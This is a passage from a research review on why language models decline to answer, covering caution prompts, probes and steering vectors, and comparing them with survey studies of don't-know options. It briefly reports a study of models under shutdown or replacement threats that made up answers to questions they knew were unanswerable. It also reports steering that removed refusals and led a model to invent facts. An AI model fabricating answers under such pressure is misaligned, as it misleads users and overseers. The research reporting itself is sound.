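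GPT-5 mini's threshold moved, but not to the level the payoffs imply. Merely mentioning a reward for declining doubled the rate of declining, and the size of the reward hardly mattered unless it was absurd. The principles raised the rate by another 13 percentage points without changing any payoff. The model seems to have treated both as hints that declining was welcome. This is close to the view that it follows the wording, except that it still declined far more often on questions it would have got wrong than on those it would have got right.

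Training can make a model respond to a stated confidence target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on prompts with different targets and matched the penalty for mistakes to each target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the average share of questions the model declined across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model followed the target only loosely, since 81% is still short of 90%.

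He and colleagues attribute the failure of an earlier attempt at the same training largely to how it adjusted scores. The training program samples several replies to a question, scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. Suppose half the replies are wrong and half decline. A penalty of 1 for wrong replies gives scores of −1 and 0, and a penalty of 9 gives −9 and 0, but both pairs become −1 and +1 after the adjustment. The size of the penalty therefore has no effect when a group contains only one or two kinds of outcome, as most groups did. He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread, then scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep the training stable.

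A model trained in the older way might therefore learn that mistakes are bad without learning that some are worse than others. That could explain why a penalty of 100 did not change GPT-5 mini's behavior, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training included that method.

### Objecting to sound questions

A caution prompt can also ask a model to look out for faulty questions. Wagner tested this in a small pilot, with the hypotheses and design fixed in advance. The pilot used 120 Reddit questions that rested on a false assumption and 120 that didn't. One prompt only asked for an answer. The other also told the model to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering.

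With the simple prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly contested none of the false premises. With the added instruction, it contested most of them, but also more than half of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B contested sound questions slightly more often than false-premise ones. The d-prime values are calculated with false-premise questions in place of would-be-wrong answers and sound questions in place of would-be-right ones.

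| Model | False premises contested | Sound questions contested | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 78% | −0.07 |

With 120 questions of each kind, these values could be off by about 0.35 in either direction. Llama's value is probably above zero, and Qwen's is indistinguishable from zero. Llama's objections to sound questions included the false claim that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic".

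Wagner concludes that "the instruction moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge". The pilot can't confirm this by comparing d-prime before and after the instruction, because neither model contested anything under the simple prompt and d-prime can't be calculated there. The set-up may have contributed to those zeros, since the simple prompt asked for a few words and allowed very short replies, and Wagner counted only explicit denials of the premise.

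As an indirect check, Wagner also asked the models outright whether each question rested on a false premise, using a larger sample from the same source. Their replies separated sound from false premises with a score of 0.65 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, d-prime is √2 × z(score), or about 0.54 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

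Llama's objections were about as selective as its direct judgements (0.47 against 0.54), so the instruction can fairly be described as lowering its bar for objecting. Qwen's objections scored −0.07, well below the 0.51 for its direct judgements, even allowing for the small sample. Moving a threshold along a scale doesn't destroy the information in the scale, so a moved threshold alone can't explain this result. Qwen had some ability to tell sound premises from false ones and didn't use it when told to object. I'd call that plain compliance. "Threshold" is therefore the wrong word for Qwen, although Wagner's account allows for this result because it also describes the models as complying by contesting indiscriminately.

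Both models had weak signals in any case. Wagner found better evidence of false premises in their internal activity than in any of their replies.

### Cautions that work in one place and not another

Milder wording can lead models to decline more selectively. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs* tested nine open models on 247 obscure questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages. One prompt specified only the format of the answer, and the other also told the models to leave the answer blank if they were uncertain. A separate model judged whether each reply was correct, incorrect or an expression of doubt.

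Under the second prompt, the models expressed doubt on 17.4% of the questions they had previously answered wrong and 9.5% of those they had answered right. The difference of 7.9 points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 11.8, so the doubt was not random. Although the first rate is nearly twice the second, the models distinguished wrong answers from right ones only weakly. The two rates give a d-prime of about 0.37, which is a third of GPT-5 mini's on PopQA and a little below Llama's in Wagner's pilot.

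Models also varied widely around the average. Llama-405B and Qwen-72B, which were the most accurate to begin with, showed the largest gaps between wrong and right answers. OpenAI's open GPT-oss models showed no clear gap. If accurate models are also better at recognising their own mistakes, the same instruction would produce a useful selection of answers from one model and a nearly random selection from another.

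The effect of a cautious prompt also depends on the task. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that told models not to guess and to reply "unanswerable" when a question couldn't be answered from the material. It served as a baseline for their own method, which changes a model's internal activity directly. The prompt's effects differed greatly between questions about images, mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue).

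| Model and task | Answerable questions right, before → after | Unanswerable questions declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, images | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% → 93.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, mathematics | 71.3% → 67.5% | 71.0% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MuSiQue | 48.3% → 36.0% | 83.3% → 90.9% |

LLaVA almost stopped answering the image questions correctly. If it declined every answerable question it missed, it declined answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rate, about 94%. Some of the misses may have been wrong answers, so it may have told the two kinds apart better than this suggests. In mathematics, Qwen gained 11 points on unanswerable problems and lost 4 on answerable ones. On MuSiQue, it lost more than it gained.

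Hasanov and colleagues call cautious prompting "a coarse global control" that encourages declining everywhere. That description fits LLaVA's image results well but Qwen's mathematics results poorly. They also apply it to a second image benchmark, MM-UPD, which pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. On MM-UPD, the prompt raised LLaVA's score from 24.6% to 37.7% when the right option was missing, and from 37.2% to 50.5% when none of the options suited the question.

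A general shift towards caution can produce such gains without making the model better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If a model can already tell the two versions of a question apart but rarely declines either, a stricter threshold for all questions will make it decline many unanswerable versions before it starts declining answerable ones.

### Ordering a model to answer

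If instructions can raise the threshold, they should also be able to lower it. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave 11 models tasks in which the right response was sometimes to decline, ask for clarification or point out an error in a proposed solution. Kumar then added instructions not to do so. For questions that might be unanswerable, Kumar told the models to pick a letter every time and not to "claim insufficient information".

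Kumar set out to study how models respond to threats to shut them down or replace them. The threats alone changed no model's accuracy by more than three percentage points. The order lowered accuracy even when paired with a harmless message. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 58%, Grok 4.20 from 80% to 63%, GPT-5.4 from 78% to 62%, and five other models by smaller amounts. Kumar counts all eight drops as significant, though the smallest, for Gemma 3 27B, would not be significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Kumar applies to the threat results.

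These overall figures mix different kinds of obedience. In the error-spotting tasks, the order described the solution as correct, so a model could fail by accepting a false statement. The tasks with unanswerable questions are more relevant, and Kumar reports their results separately for the version that combined the order with a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined every unanswerable question without the order, but with the order and threat it declined only 15.7% and made up answers to the rest. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose by about one point.

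In the scoring rule, an order to answer everything amounts to setting L at zero, so guessing carries no penalty. DeepSeek's results fit that, because it kept its knowledge and stopped declining, but they fit compliance equally well. The model had just shown that it could recognise all of these questions as unanswerable, and it still answered most of them when told not to say so. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because an outright ban on declining leaves no threshold to adjust. It does show that a model's rate of declining can fall sharply without any loss in its ability to answer.

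The models that resisted are more informative because they show that two models of similar ability can give the same instruction very different weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro but lost only about 2 points under the order with the harmless message, while Gemini lost 27. Kumar credits Anthropic's alignment training, which is plausible, but the experiment compared finished models, not training methods. The resistance was also incomplete. On ambiguous questions, with the threat and an order not to ask for clarification, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 20 points and that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 14.

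## What the network's internal activity shows

Some researchers have looked inside the networks because replies alone can't show whether a network carries a signal of uncertainty, or whether that signal affects whether the model declines. That effect is much harder to establish, because a network can carry the signal without using it.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the question, such as whether it has an answer. If the probe's predictions are accurate on new questions, the activations contain that information.

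### Signals of an unanswerable question

Wagner trained probes on the same five small models whose output confidence had failed to identify unanswerable questions. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. One set of questions, SelfAware, mixes factual questions with ones that have no settled answer, such as questions of philosophy or taste. The other, CREPE, is the set of Reddit questions that sometimes rest on false premises. Scores again run from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for perfect.

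| Basis for the prediction | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| The words of the question, with no model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The near-perfect scores on SelfAware are weaker evidence than they seem, because a classifier that saw only the words of each question reached 0.87. SelfAware's two kinds of question come from different sources and use different vocabulary. Both kinds of CREPE question come from the same forum, and the words-only classifier reached just 0.59 there. The probes also scored much lower on CREPE, but they still beat that classifier and every score Wagner could get from the models' output. A simpler method, which measures how far a question's activations lie along the line between the averages for the two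 kinds, did slightly better than the probes, at 0.74 to 0.78.

The signal also carries over between datasets that share little vocabulary. Probes that Wagner trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the models' internal activity does contain a moderate signal about whether a question is sound.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary uncertainty, where a question has an answer but the model may not know it. Probes scored about 0.6 at predicting whether the model's answer would be right for the two smallest models, and 0.80 to 0.88 for the other three. Output confidence did better on the two smallest, about as well on the next two and worse only on the largest. With margins of error around 0.1 either way, these figures give little reason to think that small models' internal activity contains much information about their mistakes beyond what their output probabilities already show.

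### Prompts that miss the signal and prompts that draw on it

In Wagner's pilot, telling two models to point out false assumptions also made them object to sound questions. Wagner then used a probe to choose which questions came with that instruction. Among questions not used to train the probe, it selected about 35%, and the rest got the simple prompt.

| Questions given the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises / sound questions contested | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises / sound questions contested |
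|---|---|---|
| All | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| The probe's 35% | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

D-prime rose from 0.47 to 0.88 for Llama and from −0.07 to 0.77 for Qwen. With only 120 questions of each kind, the improvement is well beyond chance for Qwen but less certain for Llama. The share of Llama's objections that targeted a false premise rose from 56% to 75%, so Wagner overstates the gain in saying that the probe roughly tripled the precision of the objections.

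The activations therefore contained usable information that the instruction alone did not get the models to reflect in their replies. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the models got only a one-sentence instruction.

In an earlier experiment, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found a prompt that did draw on such information. For *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, they gave three models passages with questions that the passage sometimes couldn't answer. One prompt only asked for an answer, and the other also said what to reply if the question was unanswerable. They scored both the models' declines and a set of probes by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions caught with the share of declines that were justified, and is at most 100. The table gives the results for Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, as an example.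 Its last column gives the score for declining every question, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Question set | Model, plain → with hint | Probe, plain → with hint | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia passages) | 37.3 → 91.5 | 89.9 → 89.4 | 67 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 5.7 → 85.6 | 86.1 → 86.2 | 82 |
| MuSiQue (several facts to combine) | 8.2 → 74.7 | 77.5 → 77.3 | 57 |

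The most dramatic rise was on Natural Questions, but it is the least informative because declining every question would have scored almost as well. SQuAD is better evidence because the hint raised the model's score there by 54 points, to about the level of the probe's, while the probe's score barely changed. Across the three models and three question sets, the probe's score changed by about one point or less in eight of nine cases.

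The models could evidently already distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones internally, and the hint led them to act on the distinction. If they had only been following the wording, they would have declined answerable questions too. The hint did have some of that effect, lowering scores on answerable questions by about 8 points on average, but this drop was far smaller than the gains.

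Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute, but it has two limitations. First, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the equal scores show that the two kinds of question remained separable, but the activations could still have shifted as a whole. Second, the models could check whether a passage contained an answer, and doubt about a remembered fact, such as who won the Rosenblatt Award, may work differently.

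### Changing the signal

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers can change the signal and see whether the replies change. Slobodkin and colleagues removed the part of the activations that let a probe separate answerable from unanswerable questions. In Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, this lowered the F1 score for declining on SQuAD from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model relied on something they removed. But because they removed it from the last layer, which directly determines the next word, they may have partly removed the tendency to write "unanswerable".

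In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, calculated the difference between the average activations for unanswerable and answerable questions at many points in two models. They kept the difference that, when used as a steering vector, most increased the probability of the first part of the word "unanswerable".

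Adding a large amount of this vector made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered the figures to 19.4% and 2.0%. The models' selectivity, measured by d-prime, was about 1.2 with the vector subtracted and 0.2 with it added, so adding it nearly erased their selectivity. A strong effect on declining was to be expected, because Lavi and colleagues had chosen the vector for its effect on that word.

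There is better evidence that the vector is related to unanswerability. Without any steering, a new question's position along the vector helped to classify it as answerable or unanswerable. F1 scores were 71 to 79 on SelfAware after the researchers adjusted the cut-off, but only 59 to 62 on CREPE.

### Steering confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tried to steer confidence specifically, using Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They gave it 500 questions with the same warning they gave GPT-4o. For each question it answered correctly, they calculated a margin, the probability of its best answer minus the probability of declining. Their steering vector was the average activations for 25 questions with large margins minus the average for 25 with small margins.

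Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. Subtracting the vector in the middle layers raised this to 66.5%, and adding it lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the vector subtracted and 53.7% with it added. If its answers to the questions it answered both times stayed the same, it got about 51% of those it answered only with the vector added right. Steering greatly changed how many questions Gemma declined, but the ones it stopped answering were only slightly harder than the ones it still answered.

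These rates can't show whether the steering changed the model's confidence or its threshold for answering, because adding ten points of confidence to every question has the same effect on declining as lowering the threshold by ten points. To separate the two, Kumaran and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible intermediate steps. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in policy, meaning how confidence relates to declining. They conclude that confidence causes the model to answer or decline.

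The mediation analysis is hard to interpret because its measure of confidence partly includes the outcome. Gemma declines when declining has a higher probability than any of the four answers. Confidence was measured as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of declining, which is the change in the margin that determines whether Gemma declines.

Suppose Gemma gives its best answer a probability of 40%, the other three answers 35% between them and declining 25%. Steering then raises declining to 50% and shrinks the four answers in proportion, so the best one falls to 27%. The best answer still has 53% of the four answers' total, so Gemma prefers it to the other three as strongly as before. But its margin over declining has fallen from +15 points to −23, which the analysis would count as a large loss of confidence.

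The same overlap affects the steering vector. The average probability of declining was 12% on the high-margin questions and 27% on the low-margin ones. Confidence differed more, at 64% and 29%, so the vector probably reflects both confidence in the answer and readiness to decline. Kumaran and colleagues built it from prompts with an option to decline because steering vectors usually work best in the setting they come from. A cleaner test would use a vector from the plain version and a confidence measure based only on the four answers.

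The steering shows that changing activity in the middle of the network can control whether the model declines. The narrower claim that confidence in the answer matters is still better supported by the correlation between GPT-4o's confidence in the plain version, which had no option to decline, and whether it later declined.

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict declining in all four models they analysed, even after they accounted for output probabilities. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), telling models to "use this confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN" changed almost nothing. The models kept answering hard questions even when mistakes carried heavy penalties. A model can therefore express doubt and still not act on it, even when told to.

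### A general readiness to decline

A vector that controls declining may have little to do with uncertainty. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared three reasons to decline in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It used pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant part. For missing knowledge, for example, it paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about an invented novel. Other pairs contrasted ambiguous questions with clear ones, or harmful requests with harmless ones.

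Each kind of pair gave a vector that could make the model decline more or less often, while random vectors had no effect. The vectors also affected other kinds of declines. For example, when Itai and colleagues subtracted the vector for refusing harmful requests, the model stopped expressing doubt about an unfamiliar film character and named an actress who doesn't exist.

The three vectors overlapped only slightly, with similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Still, random vectors of this length would typically be much closer to zero, within about 0.02. Itai and colleagues conclude that the vectors share a component but leave open what it represents. It could be a general readiness to decline, which a caution prompt might increase without changing the model's confidence in any answer. They didn't test caution prompts, so this is only a possibility.

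### Whether later layers override the answer

Ling and colleagues propose that when a model unnecessarily declines to answer a logic puzzle, it has worked out the right answer, but its later layers override that answer with "Unknown".

Ling and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether the models' written reasoning supported each puzzle's conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. On puzzles that the models had wrongly declined, the separate model found the right label in 40.6% of cases. Ling and colleagues present these as cases where the model that declined had the answer.

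But the reading model found the opposite label in 37.4% of cases and neither label in the remaining 22%. When it found either label, it was right 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they base the claim on the models' second attempts instead.

The reading model also made many mistakes. With no "Unknown" option, it failed to find the right label in the models' reasoning 34.4% of the time, although only 20.6% of the models' final answers were wrong. So in at least 13.8% of all cases, the reading model missed the right label even though the final answer was correct. Such errors could hide a real tendency towards the right answer, so the result does not settle the question.

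Adding the option seems to have changed the reasoning itself on the puzzles the models declined, as it would if they gave up the search for a proof too early. On those puzzles, the reading model's error rate rose from 49.7% to 59.4%. Ling and colleagues conclude that the reasoning stayed largely intact, because the overall error rate rose only to 37.0% while the models' accuracy fell by about 20 points. But most puzzles in that overall rate were ones the models didn't decline.

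Ling and colleagues also examined activations with the logit lens. This method applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would favour if processing stopped there. They compared puzzles with and without the "Unknown" option in three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. Adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. At the final layer, it multiplied that probability by roughly 120,000 in the instruction-tuned version, 220 in the base version and less than 2 in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

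The differences between versions support the claim that instruction tuning strengthens the habit. The late timing is weaker evidence for an override. To show an override, the researchers would need to find the right answer in the middle layers and then see "Unknown" replace it. They acknowledge that they didn't look for "True" or "False" in those layers.

Ordinary answers may also appear only in late layers. The logit lens translates activations into words, but middle layers may represent an answer in a form that doesn't yet correspond to a word. Listing any word as a permitted answer should also make the model more likely to choose it. If "True" rises in the same last eight layers on puzzles that the model answers correctly, the late rise of "Unknown" is just how this model normally produces an answer. Ling and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

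The steering experiments suggest an earlier stage. Steering had the largest effect on declining at layer 31 of 62 in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, around layers 17 to 20 of 36 in Itai and colleagues', and near the middle of both models in Lavi and colleagues'. The models and tasks differed, but the results fit a decision that forms about halfway through the network and is converted into a word near the end.

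### The same question under several wordings

The most useful internal evidence would come from comparing a model's activations on the same question with and without a cautious prompt. Several studies from 2026 use part of this design.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) comes closest to separating confidence from wording. It uses puzzles in which a stamp is in one of three cases. The stamp's location is certain if the prompt rules out two cases and uncertain if it rules out only one. In both versions of the instruction, the model is asked to answer from the available information, and one version adds that it should say "I don't know" if the answer can't be determined. Certainty and wording can therefore vary separately. But the uncertain puzzles have no determinate answer, so they don't test doubt about remembered facts. The two instructions also come with different opening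 words for the model's reply, which could affect the activations.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested 30 paraphrases of each question with several instructions, including one that invited "I don't know". They sorted wrong answers into three groups: those that some rewording corrected, those that no rewording corrected, and those where the model never answered correctly but sometimes expressed uncertainty. Existing methods for detecting false answers gave their highest scores to the questions with expressed uncertainty. Internal signals were most useful for the errors that no rewording corrected. A detector can therefore seem good at finding errors when it mostly finds questions that the model tends to decline.

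Kim and colleagues applied the methods only to the original wording, however, so they didn't test whether the internal signals changed with the prompt. Their results also make it harder to say what a model knows. When at least one paraphrase of a question corrected the model's answer, typically only 17% of that question's paraphrases produced a right answer in a Gemma model and 13% in a Llama model.

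Two other studies found that internal signals can persist through superficial rewording, but neither added a warning or an invitation to decline. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the network components that influence a small Qwen model's stated confidence, then reworded the request for confidence in three ways. Six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reworded the answers instead, adding phrases such as "To be precise". A probe for correctness trained on the original answers still scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

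Researchers could test this directly by training a probe under a neutral prompt to predict whether the model's answers are correct, then applying it unchanged to the same questions under a cautious prompt. If the model declined more often but the probe's scores stayed the same, the caution would not have made the model less sure of its answers. Extra declines on the questions with the next lowest scores would then suggest that the model was requiring more confidence before answering, while extra declines regardless of score would suggest that it was complying with the prompt. A general fall in the scores would be harder to interpret, because the caution might have lowered the model's confidence or the probe might be detecting the decision to decline.

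## Survey research on opinions: filters, floaters and low-effort answers

Survey researchers have debated a similar question about people for decades. People also say "don't know" more often when a question offers it as an answer. Some researchers think the option lets people with no opinion admit it, while others think it lets people avoid working out an opinion they could have given.

Researchers usually study the effect of a question's wording with a split-ballot experiment. They divide a sample at random and give each half a different wording of the same question. Because chance decides who gets which wording, a large difference between the halves' answers comes from the wording and not from differences between the people.

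In 1978 the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative (Smith, 1981, *Nonattitudes*). When the question didn't mention "don't know", 4.7% gave that answer, and when it did, 22.4% did. The difference of 17.7 points is the share of floaters, people who answer only if the question offers no way to decline. We can't tell which individuals were floaters, because each person saw only one wording.

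The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did much of the early work on floaters. In their experiments, offering a "don't know" option typically raised the share of respondents who chose that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. Other researchers mostly found smaller effects. *No Opinion/Don't Know Response Options*, an undated set of course slides, lists 11 studies from 1964 to 1991 in which the option drew 9% to 24% of respondents, averaging 16%.

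### From an added option to a preliminary question

A don't-know filter is any wording that offers or encourages "don't know" as an answer. Some filters do little more than permit it, while others ask people to justify having an opinion at all.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Listed option | "Don't know" below the other answers |
| Option in the question itself | "... or don't you have an opinion on this?" |
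| Preliminary question | "Do you have an opinion on this or not?" |
| Preliminary question that sets a standard | "Have you thought much about this issue?" |

Recent results don't neatly fit the expectation that a more explicit filter produces more "don't knows". *Public opinion without opinions?* (van de Maat, 2019) compared four versions of a questionnaire in a Dutch experiment with 5,728 people. People declined 14% of the questions when "don't know" was a listed answer and 16% when the question also mentioned it. When they could only skip questions, they declined 1%, even though the introduction said skipping was allowed. The fourth group had to answer every question.

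Van de Maat repeated parts of the experiment with two other internet panels and added preliminary questions.

| Way of declining | LISS panel | EenVandaag panel | Team Vier panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the question | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Listed "don't know" | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Saying "no" to a preliminary question | not tested | 5% | 18% |

The preliminary question drew half as many people as the listed option in one panel and twice as many in another. The LISS panel is a random sample of the Dutch population, while EenVandaag's members volunteer to answer surveys for a news programme and probably have opinions on most current issues. Team Vier pays its members for completing questionnaires, so some may have said "no" to finish faster. Van de Maat couldn't separate these possible explanations.

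In the EenVandaag panel, the wording of the preliminary question also made little difference. Asking people whether they had heard or read enough to have an opinion screened out about one percentage point more of them than asking whether they had an opinion.

### Opinions about laws nobody knows

Questions about unknown laws are useful because almost everyone should decline them. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about two obscure bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act. Without a filter, 26% to 31% gave an opinion. George Bishop and others found in 1980 that 33% of people in the Cincinnati area took sides on the Public Affairs Act, which didn't exist.

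The filter in these experiments added a few words such as "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" As Smith points out in *Educated Don't Knows*, this brought the results closer to the correct one, in which nobody gives an opinion. *No Opinion/Don't Know Response Options* reports a correlation of 0.30 between the filter and declining to give an opinion on Schuman and Presser's obscure bills. If the two halves of the sample were the same size, roughly 6% of people asked the filtered question still gave an opinion.

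The slides also give a correlation of 0.26 for real issues and describe the two effects as about equal, but the correlations don't show a large difference in the share of opinions removed. The filter removed about four-fifths of the opinions that people would otherwise have given on the obscure bills, and less than a fifth on the liberal–conservative scale. We would expect this difference if filters remove invented opinions, since they should remove far more of them when nobody can have a real one. Filters are therefore selective, at least in an extreme case like this.

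On real issues, people who didn't finish high school typically decline to answer two to three times as often as people who went to college. But on the unknown laws they declined less often than college-educated people, though only when there was no filter. Smith suggests that the less educated respondents were more confused about the issue, more willing to guess what it meant, or under more pressure to hide what they took to be their own ignorance.

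People who give an opinion on an unfamiliar law are not necessarily choosing at random. Many people who supported the Monetary Control Act seem to have inferred from its name that it would control inflation, which they wanted it to do. Their opinion about inflation was real, but they were wrong about the bill, which dealt with bank regulation. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about Chad can oppose sending it aid because they oppose foreign aid in general.

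The interview can also encourage people to answer. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran a split-ballot experiment with three invented issues and then repeated it. They concluded that people gave opinions largely because they felt pressured by how the questions were asked and how "don't know" replies were handled.

### Converse and the missing opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the public have no opinion on many political issues, including ones that politicians have fought over for years. When an interviewer asks about such an issue, these people make up an answer to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. On this view, floaters are people with no opinion, and a filter lets them say so instead of inventing one.

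Converse's evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to the same questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, at 0.3 to 0.5. Yet the overall totals barely changed, and answers four years apart were about as closely related as answers two years apart. If people had really been changing their minds, more of them should have done so over the longer period.

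He proposed instead that the public consisted of two groups, people whose opinions never changed and people who chose at random each time. People who choose at random change sides half the time, so if 20% of people change sides between two interviews, 40% are guessing. If the model is right, everyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, and their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. This was almost exactly true for a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The other questions fitted less well, so some people may really have changed their minds on those.

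Critics blamed the questions, since a person with a stable opinion may answer a vague question differently each time. Robert Erikson tested this in 1979 by looking at the people who had changed sides. If they were guessing, their answers should have been unrelated to their opinions on other issues, but the relation was still about half as strong as for people who hadn't changed (0.29 against 0.60). However, Erikson had included the questions that Converse admitted did not fit the model. Smith looked only at the power and housing question and found that its average relation to other domestic issues was about 0.43 among people who kept their position and about 0.11 among those who changed it. So guessing explains the changed answers to that question fairly well, but not changed answers in opinion surveys in general.

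All these questions already had a filter, in which the interviewers said they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion and asked people whether they had one. If Converse was right about the power and housing question, many people said they had an opinion and then guessed. So a filter may remove some invented opinions and leave many others.

A "don't know" can also come from someone who has thought a lot about an issue. Of the people who didn't take a side in the 1956 interviews, about 61% had no opinion, 34% were torn or said that it depended, and the rest were unclear. On the power and housing question in 1958, the undecided were more likely than those with no opinion to be very interested in politics (29% compared with 16%) and about five times as likely to have been to college. Discarding every "don't know" as a missing opinion would remove some of the people who had thought most about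 the question.

### Krosnick and the easy answer

The psychologist Jon Krosnick offered a different explanation in 1991. To answer an opinion question carefully, a person has to interpret it, search their memory, form a judgement from what they find and match it to one of the answers. Many people satisfice, giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the best one. Satisficing is most likely when the question is difficult and the person has little ability or motivation to answer it. "Don't know" suits such a person because it requires no work.

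Both explanations predict that people with less education or interest will decline more often, since they probably have fewer opinions and find the questions more tiring. Floaters' answers when they can't decline are more useful evidence. Those answers should be mostly noise if floaters have no opinions, but about as good as anyone else's if they have opinions and were only saving effort.

In *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook, Presser and colleagues (2002) tested the effect of offering a “no opinion” option. They used nine experiments in three household surveys, conducted in person and by telephone around 1990. Offering the option reduced the number of people who gave an opinion.

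People with the least education and those who put little effort into the interview were the most likely to choose the no-opinion option. People also chose it more often on later questions and when they answered in secret instead of aloud. The increase on later questions is good evidence for satisficing, because people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions, although it would be weaker evidence if the later questions were harder. The effect of secrecy is more ambiguous, because privacy makes it easier to be lazy but also makes it less embarrassing to admit having no opinion.

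Krosnick and colleagues then compared the quality of the answers. Among people they had interviewed twice, answers were no more consistent over time when the no-opinion option was available.

However, guessing can reduce consistency too little for one experiment to detect reliably. Suppose that 11% of the people who answered without the option were floaters. If they all guessed, a correlation of 0.60 between two interviews would fall to about 0.53. An experiment with 500 people in each half would miss a fall of that size more often than it would detect it. A single experiment that finds no loss of consistency is therefore weak evidence, and the case against guessing depends on several experiments agreeing.

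McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, used two telephone surveys in Akron, Ohio, to test whether filters make answers more reliable, and found no improvement. Schuman and Presser found that filters didn't make people's opinions on different issues more consistent with each other, although removing people who were guessing should have had that effect.

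Krosnick and others also asked people whether they would pay a certain amount, which varied from person to person, towards a plan to prevent oil spills. People responded to the price equally strongly with and without a "don't know" option. If leaving out the option had made people guess, the group should have been less sensitive to price, because someone who answers at random ignores it.

### Asking the same person twice

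A more direct way to study floaters is to give each person both wordings, and Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg did something like this in 1993. They identified people who chose "don't know" when it was available but later gave opinions on the same topic when it wasn't. Two of those later opinions had a correlation of 0.41 with each other, and together they correctly predicted 76% of these people's votes in a referendum. If the vote is treated as a choice between two sides, correcting for lucky guesses reduces 76% to 52%. That would mean about half of the floaters had a real preference and the rest were guessing, though the share with a preference would be lower if most of them voted the same way.

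Krosnick and colleagues avoided this design and gave each person only one wording, because a person's first answer can affect the second. Someone who has just said "don't know" may spend the next few minutes thinking about the issue, or may repeat the answer to seem consistent. Being asked again can also feel like pressure. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) reports a complaint from a participant who had said "don't know" to a question about the federal estate tax and later got the same question without that option. "I did not change from not knowing to knowing the answer," the participant wrote, and asked the researchers to treat the second answer as invalid.

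A language model's first answer can't affect its second if researchers try each wording in a fresh conversation. They can then identify the floaters question by question, which a split-ballot experiment with people can't do.

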